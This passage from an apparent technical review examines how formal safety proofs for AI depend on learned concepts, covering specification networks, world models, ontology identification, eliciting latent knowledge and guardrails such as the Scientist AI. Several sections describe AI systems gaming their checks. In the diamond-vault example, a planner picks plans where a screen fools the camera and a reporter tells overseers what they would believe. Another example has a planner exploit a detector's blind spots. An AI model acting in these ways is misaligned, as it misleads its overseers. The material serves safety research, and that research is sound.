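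For concepts closer to safety, the evidence is mixed. The language model that judged dialogues for Abdulhai and colleagues had clearly learned something like the human concept of deception, but a proof would need its verdicts to match people's much more closely. In the tests by Ward and colleagues, GPT-4's concept of a dangerous request may have depended more on the name of the explosive than on the instructions for making it, unlike most people's.

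An engineer can test the similarity. If she picks 3,000 situations at random and the machine agrees with people about every one, she can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree about fewer than one in 1,000 situations of that kind. The test requires no assumption about the form of the concept or the machine's language, and its result could contribute to the probabilistic bound ε.

It does require later situations to resemble the ones she tested. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, where a million safe miles may mean little if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to the cars. The robot's own planner can also change the mix of situations, as in the radio tag example. A machine that had learned "fow" instead of "fast" would pass all 3,000 tests if the engineer ran them during the day.

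## Trained networks as predicates inside a proof

An engineer who can't define "pedestrian" can use a trained network in her formula instead, as in level 4 of the scale by Dalrymple and colleagues. A network is a mathematical function, so it gives the rule "if a pedestrian is ahead, brake" an exact meaning. A verifier can then try to prove that the car obeys the rule, though the rule may not mean what she intended.

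Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a general method. ("Neuro-symbolic" systems combine neural networks with logic.) Their main example is a car that has to slow down at stop signs. A network f receives the picture from the front camera and chooses a driving command. A second network g, the *specification network*, returns "yes" if it detects a stop sign in the same picture. The rule becomes:

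**For every picture x: if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.**

### Searching for a counterexample

In the neural networks that Xie and colleagues tested, each unit, or neuron, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. The verifier gives every neuron in both networks a variable and an equation. It then adds the opposite of the rule, "g(x) = yes and f(x) is not decelerate", and a solver searches for values that satisfy all the equations and this added condition. Any solution contains a picture on which the car breaks the rule. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the rule holds for every possible picture.

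Suppose a picture is a single number x, the share of red in it. If g returns "yes" when x is above 0.6 and f slows the car when x is above 0.5, the solver looks for an x that is above 0.6 but not above 0.5. No such x exists, so the rule is true.

Xie and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. Their simplest rule was that whenever g recognises a certain sign or digit, f must classify it correctly. The verifier proved this for all 50 pairs of traffic-sign networks. It found a counterexample in all but one of the other 2,150 tasks, which covered the digits and two further rules, and it ran out of time on the remaining one. Counterexamples were to be expected, because nobody had trained the networks to obey the rules.

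The 50 proofs are harder to interpret. They cover every grid of 16 by 16 pixels, including random noise, and two separately trained networks would be unlikely to agree on all of them. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution explains the result. But a specification network that never returned "yes" would also make the rule true, regardless of f's output, and these specification networks had only 15 neurons between input and output. A proof of this kind therefore shows little without evidence that g recognises real signs.

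When a proof fails, the counterexamples can also be noise. When Xie and colleagues tested how confidently a network classified digits, the counterexamples looked nothing like digits. They therefore added an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it, usually accurately only if the picture resembles its training data. They applied the rule only where the reconstruction was close to the original, and the counterexamples then looked like digits. This made "ordinary picture" a learned predicate too, so the theorem could fail to cover a real but unusual picture.

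Larger networks are a problem for such solvers. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) makes them manageable by replacing the exact search with bounds on each network's outputs. *BehaVerify* (2026), a tool for checking robot controllers, can avoid the equations if the network's inputs are whole numbers within fixed limits. It runs the network on every combination of inputs and stores the outputs in a table, which reproduces the network exactly, including its mistakes.

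*CAMUS* (2019), a paper on specifying perception systems with simulators, points out that anyone who could find every pedestrian in a picture without error would already have solved the original problem. So g will be imperfect, but it may still be better than f, perhaps because it does only one task or is too slow to run in a car. If g is fast enough, the engineer doesn't need the solver. She can install g in the car and connect it to the brakes, and the car will satisfy the rule by construction. Either way, she has to find out how often g is wrong.

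### When both networks are wrong

In the example with the share of red, a faded stop sign might have an x of 0.4. Then g returns "no", the rule requires nothing, and the car drives on. The theorem is still true, and it implies that f ignores a real stop sign only when g has missed it too.

Xie and colleagues therefore advise training g on different data from f, and preferably giving it a different architecture. These differences should help because two detectors that each miss 1 per cent of signs will both miss only one in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but one in 100 if they miss the same signs. Separate datasets don't guarantee independence, since both may lack images taken in snow. Xie and colleagues also suggest that regulators could supply specification networks.

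A shared mistake occurred in Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*. They took their predicates from CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture or a sentence into a list of 512 numbers, and the lists for a picture and a fitting caption are similar. An engineer can therefore get a predicate for "wheels" by writing a few captions about wheels, without labelling any pictures. Mangal and colleagues wrote 522 comparisons for an image classifier with ten classes, such as "if the classifier's answer is *truck*, the picture shows wheels more strongly than ears".

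Including all of CLIP in the proof would have required too much computation, so a simple learned mapping from the classifier's internal numbers to CLIP's took its place. The solver then had to handle only the classifier's last layer, and each check took a few seconds at most. But the predicate now depended on the classifier's own representation of the picture, so it was no longer an independent test of the classifier's answer. In one case the classifier labelled a plane as a ship. CLIP identified the plane correctly when it processed the picture directly, but the numbers mapped from the classifier also gave "ship".

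Mangal and colleagues found that most of the comparisons they examined held for most test pictures, but they could prove them only in small regions of the classifier's internal space, some of which contained a single point. They note that the proofs are sound only relative to CLIP's version of each concept. They would not attempt a proof about a concept that CLIP represents badly, so someone has to find out which concepts those are.

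More recent systems query a vision-language model in words. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), the model evaluates whether statements such as "no objects on the table" are true, and the robot's planner treats "unknown" as false. This is cautious for an empty table, but would be dangerous for "a person is in the aisle", because the robot would plan as if the aisle were clear. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) translates a model's radiology report into predicates and uses clinician-audited medical rules to check whether the findings support the diagnosis. This guarantees that the report is consistent, but the method deliberately doesn't check the findings against the image, so a diagnosis can pass even if it follows from a sign of fluid that isn't in the X-ray.

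### How much the predicate's errors matter

Suppose a verifier has proved that, in situations with a real pedestrian ahead, the car fails to brake despite a "yes" from g at most 0.1 per cent of the time. Tests suggest that g misses at most 1 per cent of pedestrians. A car that fails to brake for a pedestrian does so either after a "yes" or after a "no", so

**P(no braking | pedestrian) ≤ P(g = yes and no braking | pedestrian) + P(g = no | pedestrian)**

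The right-hand side is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 per cent. The real rate reaches this figure if the car never brakes for a pedestrian that g misses. Improving the proof would hardly help, because the bound would still be 1 per cent even if the proved rate were zero.

Both percentages must refer to the same situations. If the 0.1 per cent is a share of all driving situations, and only 5 per cent of those include a pedestrian, the first term can be as high as 2 per cent and the bound rises to 3 per cent. Unlike the proved figure, the 1 per cent is an estimate from a sample.

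The sampled figure holds only for pedestrians like those in the test. Suppose g misses 20 per cent of pedestrians at dusk and none at other times, and 5 per cent of the test pictures show dusk, so the overall miss rate is 1 per cent. A delivery company then lets an AI plan its trips, and the AI moves them all to dusk because the roads are emptier. The miss rate rises to 20 per cent and the bound rises to 20.1 per cent. In general, if the system makes some situations up to k times as common as in the test, the miss rate can rise to as much as k times its test value.

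Here the planner only happened to favour conditions in which g does badly. A planner that compares many detailed plans for speed will tend to find g's mistakes, because a pedestrian that g misses doesn't slow the car down. This is the same problem as with the radio tags, and there may be no useful value of k. Dalrymple and colleagues advise engineers to assume the situations will change, since powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented ones.

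### Specifying the whole vehicle

The warehouse robot's original collision rule needed no predicate for people, because it described the whole machine and not its detector. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, recommend the same approach for most AI systems. They think a module that tells people from other objects may not need a formal specification if the engineer can require the whole vehicle to keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. The detector can then use any concepts, as long as the vehicle keeps that distance.

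This removes "pedestrian" from the specification, so a badly learned concept can no longer make the rule too weak. If the car hits a kneeling worker, it has broken the rule, however the detector classified her. But such a rule treats people and crates alike, and it can't replace rules about stop signs, which matter because of what they mean to drivers. An engineer could require the car to halt at every stop line on a map, but someone would still have to find the signs and map them.

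The proof must still account for the detector, because the car's behaviour depends on it. *Safe AI* (2022) derives a requirement for the perception network by working backwards from the rule for the whole system. The warehouse robot, for instance, needs 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second. If it starts braking when the reported distance falls to 1.5 metres, then, ignoring reaction time, the reported distance must never exceed the true distance by more than half a metre. This requirement does not use the concept of a person, but proving that the network meets it requires a description of the images the camera might produce at each distance. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for analysing such systems, runs the perception component inside a simulated vehicle and checks the behaviour of the whole. This can reveal failures but cannot prove that there are none.

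The vehicle also needs sensors to monitor its distance from objects, and these must distinguish an object from, say, a cloud of steam. Seshia and colleagues want the vehicle to check its other assumptions about its surroundings while it drives. Their examples include tracking the intentions and driving style of human drivers, which would reintroduce human concepts.

### A network in place of the camera

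No equation describes which pictures a camera can take of a runway. A sound over-approximation could allow every possible grid of pixels, but that would include pictures of a runway bending left when the real one is straight, and no controller could be safe. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a network to generate the pictures instead.

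Katz and colleagues' task was to keep a small aircraft on the runway while it taxied at 5 metres per second. The generator produced pictures from the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers that accounted for other variation, such as whether a centreline dash was visible. It learned from 10,000 flight-simulator pictures, reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. Katz and colleagues connected the generator's output to the controller's input and divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the range of steering commands that the generated pictures could produce, then used that range to calculate which cells the aircraft might enter next.

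Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its heading is reasonably straight. From headings within 10 degrees of straight, it gets close to the centre within 16 seconds. The safety rule is handwritten and uses only positions, while the learned concept, "what a runway can look like from here", is in the world model. The theorem doesn't cover real camera pictures that the generator can't produce. They measured how close the generator could come to each training picture, which is useful evidence but doesn't cover weather missing from those pictures.

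The strongest recent result is by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. A car has to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle, and they divided its starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Using an existing generator of greyscale images, they showed that the car always stops in time in 6,536 cells and that each of the other 3,464 contains a starting point from which it fails. The best earlier method left 3,868 cells undecided. For colour images, which nobody had handled before, they have settled over 80 per cent of the cells so far.

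However, the complete result is for the less realistic camera model. On a structural similarity scale where identical pictures score 1, the grey generator scored 0.449 against pictures it had not seen in training, and the new colour model scored 0.823. Both comparisons used simulated pictures. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their model to a real camera.

Researchers disagree about how much variation a camera model should allow. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) generate one picture for each state, because extra inputs without a physical meaning make the verifier check pictures that no camera would take. With this model and a better way of dividing up the cells, they settled all but 8 per cent of the starting states in a pole-balancing task. In a braking task, the car's path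 with generated pictures differed from its path with recorded ones by an average of 4.45 per cent of the range of possible states. Akinwande and colleagues object that a model with one picture per state leaves out changes in lighting and weather. They use extra inputs that stand for physical quantities, so a proof can cover, for example, every level of brightness between two limits.

For a safety guarantee, Akinwande and colleagues have the better argument, since a model that allows too little variation can make a dangerous car look safe. But their inputs cover only the kinds of variation that somebody thought to include. The braking rule applies to any obstacle, while the proof covers only obstacles that look like ones the generator can draw. The theorem doesn't apply, for example, if the training pictures show a parked car and the real obstacle is a fallen cyclist.

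## Finding human concepts in a machine's own world model

Katz and colleagues could write a rule for their taxiing aircraft by hand because people had chosen the model's main variables, sideways position and heading. If a network learns to predict a whole warehouse from video, nobody chooses its variables. It might have no variable for a person, or one spread over thousands of numbers. Before an engineer can state a rule about people in that model's terms, she has to find whatever in it corresponds to a person, a problem called *ontology identification*.

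### A corridor and a diamond

Researchers first described the problem for AI systems with goals. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers a system whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. If the system replaces its classical model of physics with a quantum one, the new model may contain no atoms, and the goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. A safety specification has the same problem whenever somebody replaces the world model whose terms it uses.

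De Blanc tested a remedy on a toy example. A robot models a corridor as four positions in a row. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. A program looks for a translation from the new model to the old one, and another back. If one translates a position into the other model, takes a step there and translates the result back, the result should be as close as possible to what the starting model predicts for that step. The sensor readings should match too.

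In the best translation the program found, each end corresponds to the same end, so the goal carries over. The new middle position corresponds about half to the old second position and half to the old third. Suppose a safety rule had forbidden the third position because of a loose floorboard. Under the translation, the middle position would have about a 50 per cent chance of breaking the rule, and somebody would have to decide whether the robot may stand there. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would need too much computation for large models.

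Yudkowsky (2015) asked in *Diamond maximizer* how to program an AI with vast computing power to make as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because it seems to have an exact definition, carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The article *Ontology identification* explains why this is still hard. If the AI's models of the world can be any programs that predict its camera's output, there is no general rule for finding carbon atoms in them. If its goal refers to pictures of diamonds instead, the AI can achieve it by showing pictures of diamonds to the camera.

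The programmers could require every model to be a universe of classical atoms, with carbon labelled "type 6". But the real universe isn't made of classical atoms, so once the AI has seen the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation it can express is an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the camera. The AI would then try to make diamond in the imaginary universe outside the computer, and it isn't obvious what it would do in ours.

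A sensible person would redefine a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons. Somebody still has to decide whether carbon-14 counts, since it forms the same bonds but has two more neutrons than carbon-12. The article compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, whose brains have many of the same parts as ours. That decision depends on what people value, so knowing more about brains doesn't settle it.

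New physics is less of a threat to a formal guarantee, because people can freeze the world model and look for the concept again only when they approve a new model. But according to the article, changes in how a machine represents familiar things will probably cause trouble long before new physics does. For example, an updated warehouse model might drop its variables for individual workers and predict flows of traffic through the aisles instead. Freezing the model also doesn't help people find the concept the first time.

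### The vault and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the *predictor* takes a camera's recording so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and a planner searches for actions whose videos look good. Under some of those actions, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it on a screen in front of the camera. The video looks fine, but the predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict the video correctly.

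Christiano and colleagues would like to train a second network, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" An engineer could then use the reporter's answer as a predicate. She would train it on simple cases, in which people can be sure what happened. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training:

- The *direct translator* looks for the diamond in the predictor's state. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator checks every point in the room.
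- The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

In simple cases people's beliefs are correct, so both reporters give the same answers and score equally well in training. When the thief puts up the screen, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If people had mislabelled some of the training cases, the simulator would score better than the translator, because it would reproduce their mistakes.

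Suppose the engineer's specification requires the reporter to answer "yes" at every moment. If the reporter is a human simulator, the verifier will prove that people watching the video would always believe the diamond was there. As with the radio tags, a planner that searches widely may then choose a plan that uses a screen.

As with "green" and "grue", the labels fit more than one concept. But here the engineer can also look at how the reporter computes its answers, so Christiano and colleagues searched for a penalty that would favour the translator. A penalty on complexity could favour it, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But with a large enough predictor, the translator becomes the more complex of the two. If the predictor represents the world as quantum fields, for example, the translator needs a long chain of definitions to get from fields to atoms,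 from atoms to solid bodies and from those to a diamond.

They think penalising computing time is more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to analyse the video from scratch. The penalty might still fail if the training cases are easy to reason about, a question they left open.

The Alignment Research Center, where they worked, then offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32, although it had a possible counterexample to every main type of proposal. One winner noticed that the simulator's answers can change abruptly. In a series of thefts where the screen goes up faster each time, the simulator answers that the diamond is gone until the screen goes up between two frames of the video, then suddenly answers that it is safe. The translator's answers hardly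 change, so one could penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's state changes only slightly. But if a predictor stored its picture of the world as sentences, inserting the word "not" would change its state only slightly but greatly change the world it described, so the translator's answers would jump too.

These counterexamples only have to be possible, not likely, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case. In practice, training might well produce a translator. A guarantee wouldn't have to cover the worst case if somebody could bound the probability of getting a simulator, but the failed proposals don't supply such a bound.

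*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves part of this difficulty for highly capable AIs that an evaluator trains by scoring their answers. If the evaluator makes mistakes that an AI can learn to predict, every AI that does as well as possible in training will give the evaluator's answers instead of its own best guesses. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a method that judges AIs only by their behaviour may still produce an AI that gives the evaluator's answers, though the theorem doesn't show that it will. The theorem doesn't cover methods that use evidence about the AI's internals.

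Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and the evaluator describe the world with the same variables. Even with these shared concepts, the AI might learn to report what people would believe. If the AI's model were unfamiliar, we would also have to find our concepts in it.

### What a safe translator would imply

Some researchers replied to Christiano and colleagues by asking what would follow if somebody solved the problem. They set two requirements for a method of training reporters. Given correct labels, the reporter must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may answer "no" too often. It must also answer "yes" in at least one case outside the set that people labelled. The researchers assume too that one can keep finding predictors whose internal states contain the information for the next step. Their argument then runs as follows:

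1. People label a set of easy cases without making any mistakes.
2. The method produces a reporter that answers "yes" in some case outside this set. This answer must be correct, because the reporter never gives a wrong "yes".
3. People add the new "yes" cases to the labelled set, which is now larger and still free of errors.
4. They apply the method again, with a new predictor if necessary. The new reporter must answer "yes" in a case outside the larger set.
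5. They repeat this and keep all the reporters. The collection answers "yes" whenever any member does, so it never gives a wrong "yes" either.
6. The process has no reason to stop until it has answered every case correctly.

A few easy labels would thus have produced an oracle that applied a human concept correctly in situations no human understands, which the researchers find hard to believe. Suppose a surgical robot could turn a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would look healthy, but it would starve because it could no longer digest any food on Earth. Mirroring a diamond would do no harm. A reporter would need to know what people value in dogs and diamonds to recognise that "healthy" shouldn't extend to the mirrored dog while "diamond" may extend to the mirrored diamond. The labels contained no information about that. A reporter designed to stop before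 such cases would need the same knowledge to recognise them.

The researchers acknowledge that they have not found a formal impossibility result or shown that the process ever ends. Critics objected that the argument starts with questions that have objective answers, then moves to cases where the question itself has become unclear. Excluding the unclear cases makes it less surprising that the process gets the rest right. A reporter could also answer "ambiguous" when it is uncertain, and a planner could choose only plans that get a definite "yes".

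The critics seem right that the argument doesn't rule out a useful translator, since a method might extend the labels a long way before running out of suitable predictors. The argument also depends heavily on the reporter never being wrong. If each round had an independent 1 per cent chance of adding a wrong label, the chance of at least one wrong label after 100 rounds would be 63 per cent. So a very reliable but fallible reporter doesn't lead to the oracle, though it doesn't give the engineer an absolute guarantee either.

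### When two models must share a variable

There are reasons to hope that a good predictor will contain human concepts anyway. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they hear it. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) shows when one model's variables must be recoverable from another's.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between them with a *latent* variable, one that neither observes directly. Alice's latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

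- *Mediation*: once one knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: one can work out Λ from either observable alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Suppose all the crates in a delivery are the same colour, either red or blue. X₁ is a photograph of one crate and X₂ is a photograph of another. Each crate has scratches, which are unrelated to its colour and to the other crate's scratches. Alice's latent is the colour. It meets both conditions because either photograph shows it and nothing else connects the two photographs.

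Bob's latent variable is the factory that sent the delivery, and he has no variable for colour. Factories 1 and 2 paint their crates red, factories 3 and 4 paint theirs blue, and the crates don't differ in any other way. Alice's variable, the colour, is therefore a function of Bob's. Knowing the colour isn't enough to work out the factory, so the translation only goes from Bob's variable to Alice's.

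Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent that Bob could use to explain the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. Bob's latent accounts for everything the two photographs have in common, so it must contain whatever can be learned from each of them separately. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use either photograph as his latent, so Alice's latent has to be recoverable from each one.

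Temperature in a gas at equilibrium is approximately natural. One can estimate it precisely from any moderately large part of the gas, and distant parts are nearly independent once the temperature is known. This would help de Blanc's system, because even a quantum model with no atoms would determine the temperature if it captured how the parts of the gas are connected.

The theorem also allows for small errors. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000, and the coin's bias is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The bias mediates between the two batches. Whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch is approximately redundant, because Carol can nearly always tell from the second batch. She is unsure only when the coin is almost fair, and her average uncertainty is 0.058 bits. The theorem implies that anyone who knows the bias can work out which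 side came up more often in the first batch with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

For a safety guarantee, 0.12 bits is a lot, because the best guess can still be wrong in up to 6 per cent of cases, and those could be the dangerous ones. If two cameras film an aisle, either usually shows whether a person is there, but crates can hide a kneeling worker from one of them. Such cases may be too rare to affect the average much, but the engineer is especially worried about them.

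The theorem also requires the two models to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, agree on how to divide the world into these two parts, and each explain the whole connection between them. Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. When there is one, the theorem shows that a translation exists but not how to find it, and the translation may be very complicated. The theorem therefore doesn't give Christiano and colleagues a way to favour the translator over the simulator.

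### Do trained networks converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three co-authors proposed that increasingly capable networks converge on a common representation of the world, whether they learn from pictures or text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their main test used 1,024 pictures with captions. A vision network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same with each caption. For each picture and its caption, the test finds the ten other pictures and the ten other captions with the most similar lists. The score is the average share of these neighbours that match, which would be about 0.01 for unrelated networks and 1 for identical ones. They found that stronger language models scored higher.

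*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with many more pictures and captions to choose neighbours from. The score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, which is still far above chance. In a small collection, both networks may match a car with another car because nothing else is closer. In a large one, the vision network finds cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. The score stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the networks share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

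Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different flaw. Larger networks can appear more similar by chance, because they use longer lists of numbers and have more layers to compare. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions and measured how similar the networks looked when nothing matched. The correction lowered the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the overall arrangement of all the items, but left it near 0.85 for shared neighbours.

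Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can cause the fall, so networks may still be converging in their overall arrangement.

The most recent test, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026), compared newer models. On the original Wikipedia pictures, the best score between a vision network and a language model was 0.143, whereas two vision networks reached 0.538. With clearer and more detailed captions, the vision-language score rose above 0.3. On the most detailed set, language models that did better on a test of general knowledge agreed more with vision networks (correlation 0.66).

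Shared neighbours are probably more useful than a shared overall arrangement to an engineer who needs a predicate, because a predicate only has to put similar cases on the same side of a line. But she also needs the fine detail on which the networks disagree, because the broad categories that separate people from forklifts may not separate a kneeling worker from a heap of sacks.

Similar representations in different networks also don't show that the networks share human concepts. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the similarity may come from accidental correlations. For example, two networks could both have learned to recognise workers by their yellow jackets. Most of these tests compare networks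 that process pictures or text, whereas a guarantee needs a model that predicts the effects of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence between such models as largely unexplored.

### Consent and other social concepts

These tests mostly use pictures of visible things, so high scores are weak evidence that networks converge on the concept of consent.

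The conditions for natural latents give a better idea of what to expect. Let X₁ be the worker's answer on the tablet and X₂ her behaviour when the robot comes close. A frightened worker may say yes and stand still, as a willing one would. Neither observation then shows whether she agreed freely, so redundancy fails. If X₁ is instead what she tells a friend that evening and X₂ is whether she asks for a transfer, both may depend on how she felt about the robot. A variable like "unwilling" would be useful to a machine that predicted such things well, and an engineer might be able to find it.

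Consent also depends on rules that people make. In an example from the argument against safe translators, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a valid local licence. The organisers could have extended their categories in several reasonable ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. Even with complete information about the pilot's flying, a machine could not have predicted which one they would choose.

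Similarly, people decide how much pressure makes a worker's consent invalid, and the threshold varies by country and period. A network trained only on video of the warehouse would have little chance of learning that threshold, but one trained on laws, court judgments and people's arguments about them might have a fairly good idea of it.

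## Leaving the concept in ordinary language

A network that has learned from laws, court judgments and everyday arguments already works with words such as "harm" and "consent". So an engineer could write her rule in English, such as "the robot must not harm anyone", instead of looking for the concept inside the network. A second AI would read the rule and estimate how likely each proposed action is to break it. This is level 2 on the scale by Dalrymple and colleagues.

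The most detailed proposal of this kind is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). In the proposed system, people describe a harmful event, H, in a sentence. A trained predictor estimates the probability of H, and the system withholds any output that would raise that probability too much. Nobody has to write causal equations for harm or choose a default to measure it against.

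### A committee with one right member

The bound behind this idea comes from *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses the example of a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. The correct member may be outvoted if the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, but if it adopts the highest estimate of the danger that any member gives, the true danger can't be greater.

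Real theories aren't equally plausible, and there are too many to consult. Bengio and colleagues therefore rank them by how probable the evidence so far makes them. A theory gets a seat on the committee if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. Let P₀ be the probability that the true theory had before any evidence came in. If α is less than δ·P₀, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

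**P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) of any theory on the committee**

at every moment and for every action the system considers. The proof works because evidence that the true theory generates rarely counts heavily against it. The chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ.

Theories can differ about what "harm" means as well as about how the world works, so the same method could cover several readings of one sentence. The open problems listed in the 2024 paper include how to turn an English sentence into a set of weighted readings.

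### Several readings at once

Suppose the warehouse robot proposes to overtake a worker from behind in a narrow aisle, and the machine that interprets the rule is unsure how widely the engineer meant "harm":

| Reading of "harm" | Weight | Probability that overtaking causes it |
|---|---|---|
| An injury that needs treatment | 0.6 | 0.001 |
| Any pain, including a bruise | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Any pain or fright | 0.1 | 0.4 |

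The average risk is 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0466, and the cautious maximum is 0.4. With a limit of 5 per cent, the robot may overtake if the system uses the average, but not if it uses the maximum. To cover the "pain or fright" reading with 95 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and all three readings then count towards the maximum. If somebody sets α at 0.2 to make the robot less cautious, that reading is excluded and the maximum drops to 0.02.

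Suppose the robot proposes to park in front of a fire exit. Fires are rare, so the probability of pain or fright might be 0.00001 under all three readings. The average and the maximum are then both 0.00001, and both systems let the robot park there. But the engineer may have meant that exposing people to serious danger is itself a harm, in which case parking there is certain to cause harm. Neither calculation includes that reading, so being more cautious about the other three doesn't help. The theorem has the same limitation, because it requires P₀ to be greater than zero.

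If the engineer gave every conceivable reading a tiny weight, α would have to be even smaller, and the committee would include many strange readings. If 20 of these each independently ruled out a tenth of all harmless actions, the robot would be allowed to perform only 12 per cent of those actions, and with 50 such readings, only 0.5 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues saw this effect in a simulated game. An agent repeatedly chose one of ten options with unknown payoffs, and a payoff above a limit caused an explosion that killed the agent. With the lowest values of α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned very little. They don't yet have a way to limit this overcaution.

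### The Scientist AI

The 2026 design, which Bengio and colleagues call the Scientist AI, has a component called the Predictor that works with *statement-variables*. Each one pairs a sentence that is either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", with a variable that equals 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. "Yoshua said hello" can name such a variable, but "Hello!" can't because it is neither true nor false. For two sentences x and y, the Predictor outputs Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true if x is. Training pushes Q towards the *Bayesian posterior* Pₙ, the probabilities that follow from a broad starting distribution and n recorded observations.

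Most of the available text records what people say, and people can be mistaken or dishonest. A separate process would therefore label each record before training. Measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as facts. Everything else becomes a *communication act*, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards becomes a true record of what the society stated in 2025. Whether the Earth actually accelerates upwards is a separate variable, which the Predictor learns to estimate as part of explaining why anyone made the claim. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling must achieve but don't supply an algorithm.

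The separation should help prevent the Predictor from becoming like the reporter that only predicts human opinion. If the engineer asks whether overtaking will harm the worker, she should get an estimate of whether it will, not of what people would say about it.

The guardrail compares releasing an output with withholding it. The system withholds the output if

**logit Q(H | c, release) − logit Q(H | c, withhold) ≥ θ**

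where c is the context, θ is a threshold that the designers choose, and logit p, the *log-odds*, is ln(p/(1 − p)). Take a threshold of 0.5. An output that raises the probability of H from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent increases the log-odds by 0.69, so the system withholds it. An output that raises the probability from 40 to 50 per cent increases the log-odds by only 0.41 and passes, although it adds a hundred times as much risk. A threshold that is strict in safe surroundings can therefore be lax when there is already substantial danger.

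The comparison also assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative choice. This ensures that the system always has a permitted option, as the default action does in Richens and colleagues' definition, but silence can be dangerous when somebody urgently needs an answer. Bengio and colleagues leave such situations to a separate analysis.

Because Q gives a single probability for H, this guardrail uses the average over readings rather than the cautious maximum. If waiting behind the worker carries a risk of 0.001, overtaking her raises the log-odds by 3.9, so the robot has to wait. A weight of 0.1 is enough for the "pain or fright" reading to stop the robot. With a weight of 0.0001, the reading would add only 0.00004 to the average and hardly affect the decision.

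### What the theorem bounds

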